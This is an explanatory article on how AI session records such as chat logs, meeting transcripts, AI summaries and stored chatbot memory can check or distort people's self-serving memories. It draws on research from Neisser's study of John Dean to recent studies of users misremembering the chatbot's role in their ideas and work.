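# AI session records as a check on biased human memory, and the risks of relying on them

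## What is an AI session record, and how does it differ from a memory?

An AI session record is any record that an AI system keeps or writes of a session with people. Examples include the log of a chatbot conversation, the log of a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on someone's instructions), and the transcript or summary that software makes of a meeting, a job interview or a police encounter. Participants also remember the session, but human memory leaves things out, changes them, and often favours the person remembering. A record can show where that has happened. It can also be wrong, and someone who reads a wrong record may later remember its contents as something they witnessed.

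In this invented example, Nadia and Owen work at a small theatre that struggles to sell its weeknight seats. They meet by video for forty minutes to plan a fix, recording the call and using an AI notetaker. Twelve minutes in, Owen asks, "Could we do something on the day, when we know what's unsold?" He types the question into a chatbot in another window, says, "OK, a few options," and reads out five. The third is to text past customers with a discount. Nadia says, "The texts, but only to people who live close enough to come that evening." They agree on £8 a seat and start the following week. The scheme works. A month after the meeting, the theatre's director asks whose idea it was, and Nadia and Owen each sincerely remember proposing it.

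Meetings like this one are now common. In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults by Kolmogorov Law, 33.4% said that an AI notetaker had been present in their meetings, according to WorkClaw, a software vendor. The sample is small and the figure is rough, but software companies are clearly making notetakers more common. In July, Google (2026) announced that automatic notes would be on by default in meetings of three or more people for customers of two business plans, starting no earlier than September 21. A month later, Google's *Take Notes for me for in-person meetings is now available* (2026) announced that the notes, with a full transcript, would also cover people meeting in the same room. Work with a chatbot usually leaves a log too, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, written for the polling company Gallup, reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their role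 in the second quarter of 2026.

### The layers of record

Nadia and Owen's meeting leaves several records, some made from others, and they stand at different distances from what happened.

The raw log, the unedited record of what people typed, said or did, is the closest to what happened. In this case there are two raw logs, the video recording and the text of Owen's chat. A raw log keeps the original wording, but it is incomplete. It leaves out whatever Nadia said to Owen in the corridor beforehand and anything either of them thought but didn't say. People also deliberately keep things out of it. In ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, describes waiting until the notetaker is off before saying anything substantive.

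The two raw logs can also give different impressions of where an idea came from. The video shows Owen listing the five options, and only the chat log shows that a chatbot wrote them. Nadia may never see that log. Microsoft's help page *Copilot no transcript meeting* reminds users that other people in a meeting cannot see their conversation with the Copilot assistant.

A transcript turns the recording into words with names attached. He, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, set out how this can work in a live meeting. Speech-recognition software cuts the audio into segments and writes down the words in each. A second program converts the voice in a segment into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from a few seconds of each participant's speech. The segment gets the name of the closest match. The trouble is that the cuts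 follow the sound of speech starting and stopping, and people who answer each other quickly leave no gap. In one meeting from a research collection, the software joined four turns by three people into a single line, then put the whole line under the name of the person whose only word had been "Yeah". (Software that works through a finished recording has an advantage here, since it can use what comes later.)

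The record also leaves out tone, so "Great, Owen" looks the same whether or not Nadia meant it. If she starts talking over the end of Owen's list, the record could put both his third option and her reply under her name.

An AI summary is a shorter account that a language model writes from a raw log or transcript, choosing what to keep and how to word it. Suppose this meeting's summary reads: "Nadia proposed texting local customers a same-day discount. The team aligned on £8." Much of this is right, but it omits Owen's opening question and the list, and it describes Nadia's pick from the list as a proposal.

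*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) traces errors of this sort to two changes that any summary of a conversation involves. The model has to condense remarks scattered over many turns into a few sentences and change "I" and "you" to a narrator's third person. The resulting errors include skipped turns, swapped speakers, events in the wrong order, questions rewritten as statements, and reasons that nobody in the conversation gave. Another error, called viewpoint distortion, bears directly on disputes about credit. If Nadia says "I've been pushing this since January" and the summary has "Nadia has pushed this since January", it presents her claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues think this is acceptable when little is at stake but a problem when a lot is, as in a conversation between a bank and its client.

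A summary also inherits mistakes from the transcript. In *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of how well AI systems understand meetings, misheard names carried over into the summaries, and tasks were assigned to the wrong person as a result. But *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two speech-recognition competitions, notes that the summarizing model can compensate for some errors in words and speaker labels. Summaries also vary with the settings. Google offers standard and longer meeting notes, so two accounts of the same meeting can leave out different things, and it warns users that either may be incomplete or inaccurate.

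Sometimes only the summary is kept. Microsoft's *Intelligent meeting recap available without saving transcript* (2026) lists as launched a Teams feature that writes a summary without keeping a transcript. *AI meeting recap without transcript to meet compliance policies* (2026), also from Microsoft, explains that the company built the feature for organisations whose policies limit or forbid keeping transcripts and recordings. The summary stays in the organiser's online storage for 120 days by default, and the organiser can delete it sooner. With this feature, Nadia and Owen would have two sentences and nothing to check them against.

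Stored user memory, the notes about a user that a chatbot carries from one session to the next, is furthest from the meeting. Owen's chatbot might keep the note "User devised a text-message discount scheme for a theatre", although Owen had asked a question and the chatbot had supplied the scheme. Users seldom ask for such notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored about them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit requests for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

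Most entries stay close to what the user wrote. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each one with the user's history, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and the other 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that last group may have come from uploaded files, which the rating model was not given. Others were plausible guesses about things the user never said, such as the entry "User likes Nirvana" for someone who had asked for "bands like Nirvana".

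Stored user memory also changes after the session ends. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes how ChatGPT now revises its notes in the background, gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July" becoming "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. This stops the chatbot from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But if a user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the stored memory could wrongly say they went.

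OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* both explain that deleting a conversation does not by itself delete what the chatbot saved from it. If Owen clears his history, the note that credits him can remain after the evidence against it is gone. He can also edit the note himself.

For the quarrel over the text messages, the layers are useful for different things:

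| Layer | Could settle | Would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Video recording | Who first mentioned texts aloud in the meeting; whether the price was £8 | Where Owen's list came from; what Nadia had thought of beforehand |
| Chat log | What Owen asked, and that the chatbot wrote the third option | What anyone said aloud |
| Transcript | The wording and order of the remarks, if the speaker labels are right | Tone; who was speaking when voices overlapped |
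| AI summary | Roughly which subjects came up and what plan came out | Who said what first; anything the model left out |
| Stored user memory | That Owen probably discussed such a scheme with the chatbot | Who proposed it, when, and in what words |

### How a human memory differs

A recording is the same every time someone plays it, but people reconstruct an event when they recall it, using the fragments they kept, their general knowledge of how such events go, and things they have learned since. Some researchers think that recall also makes the stored memory unstable for some hours, a proposed process called reconsolidation. Nadia knows that the texts worked and that she is usually the one with the marketing ideas. From that, and a real memory of talking about texts with Owen, she can put together a vivid picture of herself suggesting them. She isn't lying, and most of what she recalls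 about the meeting may well be accurate.

Stored user memory is more like human memory than like a recording, because software selects what seems useful, rewords it, and revises it as circumstances change. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, argue that personal AI is changing external memory, meaning memory kept outside the head. It used to consist of what people deliberately wrote down, as in a diary, but it now increasingly consists of what an AI system infers about them.

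Human memory holds some things that no log contains. If Nadia thought of the texts on the bus that morning and told nobody, only she can report it.

*Source memory* is memory of where an idea or fact came from, as distinct from memory of the idea itself. Nadia may remember the plan perfectly but forget that she first heard it from Owen, who was reading from a list. A *false memory* is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Owen pictures himself sketching the text message on a whiteboard during the meeting, but he did it a week later. A person can lose track of an idea's source without having a false memory, for example by just assuming that the idea was theirs. If they can also "see" themselves proposing it, they have a false memory too.

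The *misinformation effect* is the change in what people report remembering about an event after they encounter wrong information about it. Suppose Owen agreed to £8, but a colleague's email mentions "the £5 texts", and he later reports remembering that they settled on £5. An AI summary with the wrong price could plausibly have the same effect.

*Self-enhancement* is the tendency to see or remember oneself as better than the facts warrant. When asked separately how much of the plan was theirs, Nadia says 70% and Owen says 60%. These add up to 130%, so at least one of them is claiming too much. Self-enhancement may not be the reason, because each of them was present for all of their own thinking but only some of the other's.

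### What a record could correct

Suppose Nadia now watches the recording and sees Owen read out the text-message option before she has mentioned texts. Her belief about who suggested it may change even if her memory doesn't, so she may accept that it wasn't her and still picture herself suggesting it. Whether to tell the director is a separate decision.

Any of these can change without the others. Nadia could keep her belief by supposing that she had raised the texts with Owen before the recording began. She could give Owen the credit to keep the peace, without being convinced. Weeks later, she could describe the exchange correctly because she remembers the video, while her older memory of the meeting stays the same. So "What do you remember?", "What do you think happened?" and "What will you do about it?" are separate questions, and a study of one does not answer the others. Which one matters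 depends on the purpose. If the director only wants to put the right name in the annual report, Nadia and Owen just need to decide correctly, whatever they remember. A court that wants a witness's own recollection needs more than a correct conclusion.

Another limit of a record is that it can settle questions of fact but not of judgement. The recording of the meeting shows who first mentioned texts and what each person argued about the price, but it can't show whether £8 was sensible given what the two of them knew that day.

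Who proposed an idea is partly a matter of judgement. Owen asked about selling seats on the day. The chatbot came up with the texts, and Owen read them out. Nadia picked them from the list and added the restriction to people nearby. She and Owen could have a perfect log, agree on every word in it, and still disagree about which of those steps counts as proposing the idea. The language model's summary, "Nadia proposed", gives one answer in the same matter-of-fact style as the price.

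## How does memory favour the person remembering?

Nadia and Owen each remember a version of the meeting that gives them the credit. Psychologists can rarely check such memories, because most conversations aren't recorded. A famous exception comes from the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, in which aides to US President Richard Nixon tried to hide the White House's links to a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices.

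In June 1973 John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in a 245-page statement. He had no notes or diary and had used newspaper clippings to jog his memory. His account was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that a tape recorder had been running in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared the testimony with transcripts of two of the meetings.

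### What Dean got wrong, and what he got right

The earlier meeting took place on September 15, 1972. A grand jury had just indicted seven men over the break-in, none of them senior. This pleased Dean, whose job was to keep the investigation away from the White House. He testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept Nixon informed about Dean's work, and told Dean he had done a good job. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things and warned that the affair might still unravel.

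None of this is in the opening of the transcript. The closest Nixon comes to praise there is saying that Dean had had "quite a day", and Neisser notes that it's hard to tell from a written transcript whether he meant it as a compliment. Dean gave no warning either, and later in the meeting he predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" by election day. Nixon did eventually praise him for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot that rather striking phrase and remembered compliments that Nixon hadn't given him.

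Neisser thinks Dean was remembering the meeting as it should have gone, opening with praise for him. Hindsight probably shaped his memory too. By June 1973 the cover-up had failed, and Dean would look wiser if he had foreseen this than if he had promised success.

Dean remembered the first hour of the March 21, 1973 meeting much better. He had prepared a report on the whole affair and did most of the talking. His testimony gives the gist of that hour accurately, including his own line about a cancer on the presidency, though he also claimed to have warned that it would kill the President, which he hadn't. Haldeman then joined Dean and the President for about another 45 minutes, and Dean's testimony includes almost nothing from that part.

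In both parts of the March 21 meeting, Nixon said he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, whose transcript doesn't contain it. He said he could "very vividly" recall Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he said it. Neisser argues that Dean thought of March 21 as the day of his own big speech and couldn't imagine that anything else worth mentioning had happened that day.

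Neisser doubts that Dean was lying about this. The real September conversation was just as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described, so Dean gained little by inventing another. When Senator Baker asked whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean answered that he couldn't recall, although "yes" would have been easy. But Baker kept asking for exact words, and Dean eventually insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript.

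Yet Dean was right about what mattered most. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay to keep it going. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which feel like one episode but draw on many similar ones. Dean remembered the million dollars, for example, because Nixon kept bringing it up.

This is a problem for anyone who checks a memory against a single record. Nixon hoped the transcripts would discredit Dean, and a reader who checked Dean's testimony line by line against only the September transcript might well have rejected it, even though it was basically true. Likewise, if Nadia says she proposed discounts at the meeting and the recording shows she didn't, she may have proposed them at three other meetings, and finding out would require the records of those meetings.

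Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, because he was ambitious and the stakes were enormous. One man's testimony can't show how common such errors are.

### Remembering a better version

In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020), Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues looked for the same tendency in people with much less to lose. Participants decided five times how to split a sum of money, each time with a different anonymous stranger. After a short numeracy test, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given away on average. In the first two experiments, in a laboratory in Zurich, an answer within 10% of the truth earned five Swiss francs. In the online experiments that followed, participants lost 2% of a bonus for every 1% they were off.

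In all but the first experiment, participants also said what split they considered fair before making any decisions. Those who then gave less than their own standard tended to remember giving more than they actually did. Those who met their standard showed no such tendency, even if it was low and they had given little.

Carlson and colleagues express the error as an effect size, which compares an average difference with how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For people who broke their own standard, the effect size was 0.54, 0.30 and 0.40 in the three experiments that asked about fairness and let people choose freely. For everyone else it was 0.04 or less. The main analyses used 2,235 of the 3,190 participants in the five experiments. Most of those excluded were online participants who failed comprehension checks or suspected a trick, and the key findings held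 when everyone was included.

In the third experiment, 79 of the 143 people who had broken their standard made no error. Memory is biased in the sense that the errors people do make tend to favour them, which can be true even when memory is usually right.

Memory for school grades shows the same bias over much longer periods and, unlike most memories, can be checked against an official record. Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996), in *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, checked 3,220 grades that 99 college students recalled from high school. The students got 89% of their As right but only 29% of their Ds, and most of their errors were upward. Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008), in *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, asked 276 people who had graduated between one and 54 years earlier to recall their college grades. They correctly recalled 3,025 of 3,967 grades, or 76%.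 When they gave a wrong grade rather than none, it was too high 81% of the time.

The graduates left out more grades as the years passed, but their errors were already inflated soon after graduation and did not become more so. Similarly, in the high-school results, students who forgot more grades did not have more lopsided errors. Bahrick and his co-authors conclude that people first forget a grade for ordinary reasons, not because they wish it had been better, and then reconstruct it in a pleasing direction.

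Asking people how sure they are helps only partly. In the study of graduates, confident answers were more often correct, but confidence was unrelated to distortion, so a confident person's mistake may still be a flattering one. Carlson and colleagues found that less confident people made larger errors, but they asked about decisions made only minutes earlier.

### Losing the unflattering parts

People can also keep a good opinion of themselves by forgetting the evidence against it. *Mnemic Neglect*, by Sedikides, Green and colleagues, reviews a series of experiments on this, most of which vary one design. Participants read 32 statements about things a person would do, such as "You would make fun of others because of their looks". The statements are about the participants themselves for half of the group and about someone named Chris for the rest. Some statements are flattering and others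 aren't, and they concern either traits that people care about a lot, like kindness and trustworthiness, or less important ones, like modesty. After a short distraction, participants write down every statement they can remember.

People recall serious criticism less often when it is about them than when the same criticism is about someone else, an effect called *mnemic neglect*. Since the criticisms are identical, the difference can't come from some being more memorable than others. In one experiment, people recalled 27% of the serious criticisms of themselves and 35% of those of someone else. The standard design uses eight such criticisms, so the gap is about two-thirds of one criticism per person.

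The effect appears both when participants believe a personality test produced the statements and when they know they are only imagining the feedback. Sedikides and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the effect is strong. It could equally raise doubts about how well these experiments represent criticism from an actual boss.

The proposed mechanism is that people take in a threatening statement but don't dwell on it or connect it with what they already know about themselves, so they later have few associations to help them recall it. Zengel, Wells and Skowronski (2018) tested parts of this in *The Waxing and Waning of Mnemic Neglect*. Reading times gave no sign that people hurried past criticism of themselves in particular, so they don't seem to be simply avoiding it. The effect faded when participants were distracted while reading, perhaps because they couldn't then think deeply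 about any of the statements.

Several other things weaken it:

- **The trait can change.** People who heard that the traits in question were fixed for life recalled 18% of the serious criticisms of themselves, against 32% for Chris. For people who heard that the traits were changeable, the figures were 26% and 32%.
- **The critic is close.** People remembered 35% of such criticisms when they thought a close friend or partner had chosen them, and 29% when they thought a stranger had.
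- **They are thinking about improvement.** After a word puzzle full of terms like "improved" and "aspirations", people recalled slightly more criticism of themselves (39%) than of Chris (36%).
- **They have just had a boost.** The effect vanished in people who had heard that they were more creative than 93% of their peers.
- **The criticism is weak.** "You often lie to your parents" is a threat to someone who values honesty. Walking off with a bank's pen isn't much of one, and people didn't neglect it.

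Anxious people also tend to remember the criticism. Findings for people in persistently low spirits are mixed.

The most useful exception for present purposes is recognition. Zengel and colleagues showed participants a mixture of old and new statements and asked which ones they had read before. People recognised serious criticism of themselves about as well as they should have, with no sign of neglect. So they had stored the criticism and could identify it when they saw it, but it was less likely to come to mind unprompted. (The recognition test always followed the recall test, which might have affected the result.)

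The evidence for mnemic neglect is narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Zengel and colleagues searched for publications on it in December 2017 and found 22, many from one research team. Their replications strengthen the evidence, although two of the three researchers also co-wrote the review by Sedikides and colleagues. They found the effect after 48 hours as well as after a few minutes, but only 29 people were left in the 48-hour groups. In one experiment in the review, Black students showed the effect (15% for themselves, 25% for Chris) but White students didn't (31% and 29%). The experimenters had expected a stronger effect in Black students, who have more experience of hostile judgements, but a general human tendency ought to have appeared in the White students too.

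### Wishful thinking or ordinary guesswork?

One explanation of biased recall, called *motivated memory*, is that people remember what serves their self-image or other psychological needs. This fits everything described so far, but a simpler explanation for at least some of it is that people who can't remember something fill the gap with what is usually true of them.

Take a student who earned nine Bs and a D, has forgotten all ten grades, and guesses B every time. This gives nine correct answers and one error, and the error is flattering, but no wish to look good was involved. Dean might have done something similar when he recalled Nixon asking him to sit down, because people usually do say that to visitors. (Or Nixon waved at a chair, which Neisser points out would not be in a transcript.)

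Guesswork should produce unflattering errors as well. A student with nine Bs and an A who forgot the A would probably guess B, which is too low. So whether inflated grades are evidence of a motive depends partly on which grades people actually received. Bahrick and colleagues accept that people fill gaps from general knowledge, but argue that most people also lean towards the more gratifying answer. They found more distortion in better students, but guesswork might also explain that, since a good student's unusual grades are mostly low ones.

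The money-splitting experiments give a cleaner test, because some participants had given more than they called fair. If people were reconstructing their choices from their idea of fairness, these participants should have remembered giving less than they did. Carlson and colleagues found no such tendency. When over-givers misremembered, their figures were too high about as often as too low, while the errors of people who had given less than they called fair were mostly too high.

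The researchers then took away the choice. Each new participant had to make the same five transfers as an earlier one, after reading that the amounts were predetermined and that they bore no responsibility for them. If something about the stingy sets of numbers made them easy to inflate, people who had to copy them should have shown the bias too, but they didn't clearly do so. However, people whose forced transfers fell below their own standard still remembered giving more than they had, with an effect size of 0.28. When Carlson and colleagues split this group by how responsible people said they felt, the 138 who felt no responsibility showed no bias (0.05), while the 79 who felt some did (0.50).

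Motivated memory predicts this result, but the evidence is weaker than random assignment would have given, because the participants sorted themselves into the two groups. As the researchers acknowledge, people who feel responsible for a number they were told to enter may be unusual in other ways. The researchers also can't completely rule out lying, though it would have been odd to lie when it cost money, the strangers would never hear it, and the experimenters could check.

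If people protect their self-image by forgetting, they should be particularly bad at remembering their misdeeds. Kouchaki and Gino reported in 2016 that they were, and called this "unethical amnesia". But Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, point out that eight of the nine original studies measured only how the memories felt, such as how vivid they were. These measures don't show whether the memories were accurate.

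In the one study of accuracy, 88 participants read a story about an exam, imagining themselves as a main character who either cheated or didn't, and took a true-or-false test on it a week later. Those who imagined cheating got 14.37 of 18 questions right on average, and the others got 15.23, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Stanley and colleagues repeated this with 228 people, and those who imagined cheating did slightly better (13.15 against 12.52). They repeated it again with 232 people and found almost no difference. Their third study, with 228 people, replaced the exam with a driver who dents a parked car and either leaves a note or drives off. Those who imagined driving off scored a little higher. None of the differences in these three studies was significant.

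That is a good reason to stop believing in unethical amnesia for imagined acts, but it is much weaker evidence about real ones. The people reading those stories hadn't done anything wrong, and the questions were about details common to both versions, so nobody had to recall the cheating itself. The participants in the money experiments had actually kept the money, and had to recall what counted against them. Memory for serious wrongdoing may be different again. Stanley and colleagues cite interviews with 105 convicted criminals, half of whom had repeated, intrusive memories of their crimes.

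Good mood is another possible explanation. People in a good mood recall pleasant things more easily, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time, so their memories could be flattering even without a need to protect the self. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, noted that the two explanations lead to different predictions for people in a bad mood. If mood is responsible, those people should remember bad news better than good.

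In the laboratory experiment in Lyon, students took a short intelligence test and learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen others. A month later, 294 of them returned and watched film clips meant to leave them cheerful, upset or neither. They then tried to recall their result, and earned two euros for a correct answer. The researchers also ran an online version with 753 US adults, who tried to recall their results after about ten days. This version had no film clips, so the researchers compared people by the mood they reported. "Good news" in the table means beating at least two of the three others.

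| Group in Prati and Saucet | Recalled good news correctly | Recalled bad news correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students, neutral clip | 89% | 75% |
| Students, cheerful clip | 82% | 71% |
| Students, upsetting clip | 88% | 77% |
| US adults, better mood | 72% | 65% |
| US adults, worse mood | 74% | 63% |

Every group remembered good news better than bad, including the two in a bad mood. The difference was not significant for the upset students (p = .079) or the cheerful ones (p = .106), even on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient. The evidence is stronger for US adults in a worse mood (p = .011), but "worse" means only the lower half of a sample that was cheerful on average. Earlier meta-analyses that Prati and Saucet cite found that the advantage of good news disappears in people whose mood is naturally low, and that clinically depressed people remember bad news better. So mood matters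 for some people, but it doesn't seem to cause the bias in most.

Ruling out mood does not establish a motive, and Prati and Saucet say they did not aim to prove one. Guesswork could still explain some of their result. A person who has forgotten the feedback and thinks they are fairly bright will probably guess that they beat two or three of the others. Only the exact number counted as correct, so this guess would often be wrong after good news and always wrong after bad news. The best evidence for a motive is still the comparison between people who gave less than their standard and people who gave more, but it involves small sums and memories a few minutes old. People probably guess when they have to, and guess a little generously when their self-respect is at stake.

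### Which record would catch the error?

Exposing a distorted memory takes different records from exposing selective forgetting. A distorted memory contains a specific claim that someone can check. If a person says they gave away 40%, got a B in chemistry, or wrote most of a report without the chatbot, one figure or a few lines of a log may be enough to check it.

Some claims depend on exact words and their order. Testing Dean's story that Nixon greeted him with praise requires the recording or a good transcript. An AI summary could easily mislead. "The President commended Dean's handling of the case" would be a fair summary of the September meeting as a whole, but it would also appear to confirm Dean's account of the opening minutes, which was almost entirely wrong.

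Selective forgetting is harder to catch because it leaves no false statement to check. Suppose Owen had reminded Nadia during the call that her last discount scheme lost money. A month later, she describes the meeting to the director and leaves this out because she has forgotten it. Everything she says is true, so checking each statement against the recording would reveal no error. To notice the omission, the director has to go through the recording and look for what is missing from Nadia's account.

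That requires a raw log or a full transcript. A summary might also omit Owen's remark, since it had no bearing on the plan they agreed. Nadia's memory and the summary would then match, which would look like confirmation even though both had left out the remark. If Nadia saw the remark in the transcript, the recognition experiments suggest she would have a fair chance of remembering it.

Dean's account of the million dollars also shows why the date of a record matters. He placed the remarks on March 13, and going by that day's transcript alone, he seems to have invented them. The transcript of March 21 shows that he reported the words correctly but misdated them.

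None of these records could show why Nadia's memory favours her, or even that she is biased. If her errors were random, about half of them would still be in her favour. Bahrick and his co-authors could detect a bias because they had thousands of grades to check, whereas the director has only one meeting.

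## What do people misremember about their own sessions with AI?

Bahrick and his co-authors had to obtain old school records to check what people remembered of their grades. Chatbot sessions are easier to check because the software usually keeps a log. Researchers have begun to compare these logs with what users remember or believe about their work.

### Whose idea was it?

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Nadia and Owen's dispute, reported in *The AI Memory Gap*. They gave 184 adults in the US and UK eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants gave five ideas per problem, in a few keywords each. For half of the problems they worked alone. For the other half they had to copy their ideas from a chatbot, and could delete words but not type any. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas, again alternating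 between working alone and using the chatbot. Every participant therefore ended up with four kinds of ideas, since either they or the chatbot had come up with each idea, and either they or the chatbot had explained it.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second part would test their memory of the first. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support, and how sure they were of each answer. They couldn't see the original keywords or the chat. The figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

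| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea (0–100) | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |

When people had taken an idea from the chatbot and explained it themselves, they correctly identified its source only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Otherwise, they said they had come up with the idea alone.

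People also failed to claim some of their own ideas, so vanity alone doesn't explain the errors. When they had thought of something themselves and the chatbot had explained it, they claimed the idea only 64% of the time. So when one side supplied the idea and the other wrote it up, people called the idea their own about equally often whether it was theirs or the chatbot's. Across all four combinations of idea source and writer, who had written the sentence affected their answers about as much as who had supplied the idea.

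Zindulka and colleagues explain this with the source monitoring framework, a theory of memory which holds that people infer where a memory came from based on what it is like, for example whether it includes sights and sounds, a time and place, or the effort of thinking something through. If those clues are faint, people go by how familiar the memory seems or how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has spent a minute turning a chatbot's keywords into a sentence will remember thinking about the idea, and can easily mistake this for having thought of it. Nadia, who worked out that the texts should go only to people nearby, could make the same mistake.

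People did better on the sentences, which they had in front of them. They may have worked out some of the answers instead of remembering them, as 58% later mentioned using clues such as tone, grammar or British and American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues argue that people relied mostly on memory, since participants in other studies identify AI-written text correctly only 50–55% of the time. But telling a chatbot's style from one's own is surely easier than telling it from a stranger's.

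People tended to give themselves too much credit only for ideas, and only slightly. Zindulka and colleagues used a second statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimated that when people recognised a sentence, they truly remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time. When they had forgotten it, they guessed "on my own" 57% of the time. They remembered who wrote the sentence itself 62% of the time, and when they had forgotten, they guessed "with AI support" 60% of the time.

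When in doubt, people tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the chatbot with the wording. This could be self-enhancement if they are prouder of their ideas than of their sentences. It could equally be sensible guesswork, because an idea of unknown origin feels like one's own, while smooth prose looks like a chatbot's. Participants also had little reason to flatter themselves, since they received a fixed payment and no credit for their ideas. People might show more bias when a promotion is at stake than they did in this task about plastic waste.

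Participants overrated their memories. At the end, they estimated how many of their answers were right, and these estimates averaged 12% above their actual scores for ideas and 6% above for sentences. Their confidence in an individual answer was also a poor guide to whether it was right. For chatbot ideas that they had explained themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, only five points lower than for ideas they had handled entirely alone. Among the answers about those chatbot ideas, the more confident ones were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right.

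In the experiment, "with AI support" doesn't always mean that the idea was the chatbot's. A participant could type in their own idea, paste back the reply, and be marked wrong for later calling the idea theirs. But this would have affected the chatbot's ideas equally whoever explained them later, so it can't account for the drop from 79% to 38%. It is harder to know how far the results carry over to ordinary work, because participants did everything in one sitting, with a small model (GPT-4.1-mini), on problems they hadn't chosen.

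### What people think they ask for

People can also be wrong about their habits. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied the personal questions that people put to chatbots, and in particular whether users ask the chatbot to settle a question or to help them settle it. They call the first "oracle" use, after the oracles that ancient Greeks consulted, and divide it into four roles, each with an alternative:

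| What the user wants | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: explains why the user procrastinates | Contextualizer: lists common reasons for procrastinating |
| To judge something | Evaluator: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what its fairness might depend on |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: plans the user's evening | Strategist: suggests several ways to spend it |
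| To express themselves | Ghost-writer: writes the love letter | Editor: improves the user's own draft |

The researchers recruited 52 US adults who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants first said which of these roles they had used AI in and ranked them by frequency, without seeing the technical names. They then downloaded their chat histories and uploaded them to a tool that used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label all 140,834 messages, the earliest from December 2022.

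Only 12 of the 52 people named their most frequent role correctly. Picking one of the eight roles at random would have given six or seven correct answers.

People underestimated how often they used the chatbot in oracle roles and overestimated how often they asked for help with their own thinking. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent uses, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles. When people put an alternative role in their top three, it was in their bottom three 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles. As a group, they ranked having the chatbot decide for them third, when it was first, and having it lay out different perspectives second, when it was second to last. The results were much the same when the researchers counted only the last six months, the period they had asked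 about.

If people had just lost count, their errors should have been more even. Instead, the errors make people look more independent than their messages suggest, which fits self-enhancement. Alternatively, people may remember an hour spent weighing up a career change with a chatbot better than thirty one-line questions about what to cook or wear.

Some of the gap may not be a memory error. A log shows what someone asked, but not what they did with the answer. A person who types "Was my manager unfair?" may just want another opinion to compare with a friend's, and could reasonably call that help with thinking, but the labelling model would call it oracle use. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them. The labels are also debatable, since each of two human experts chose the same label as the model for just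 under three-quarters of the messages in a test set.

The tool then showed participants charts of their own use, with examples from their messages. Nearly all (92%) agreed that the report was accurate, and 67% expressed surprise in their written comments. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" and another felt "a little gross". When the researchers asked participants for one change they would make, 19 of the 52 said they would use AI less as an oracle. Seven wanted to use AI more and six planned no change, but nobody checked whether participants followed through.

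The 92% is weaker support for the labels than it sounds, because these people had just shown that they didn't know their own habits well enough to judge a chart of them reliably. Some may have recognised the truth, but others may have deferred to a percentage that looked authoritative.

### How much time AI saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people can be wrong about whether AI saved them time. In this trial, 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for that task.

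Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The researchers calculated the slowdown from times that the programmers had reported themselves, task by task. Each programmer had also done roughly half of their tasks without AI, so they had something to compare with. Yet their general impression was much closer to what they had predicted at the start, and doesn't seem to have come from the times they reported.

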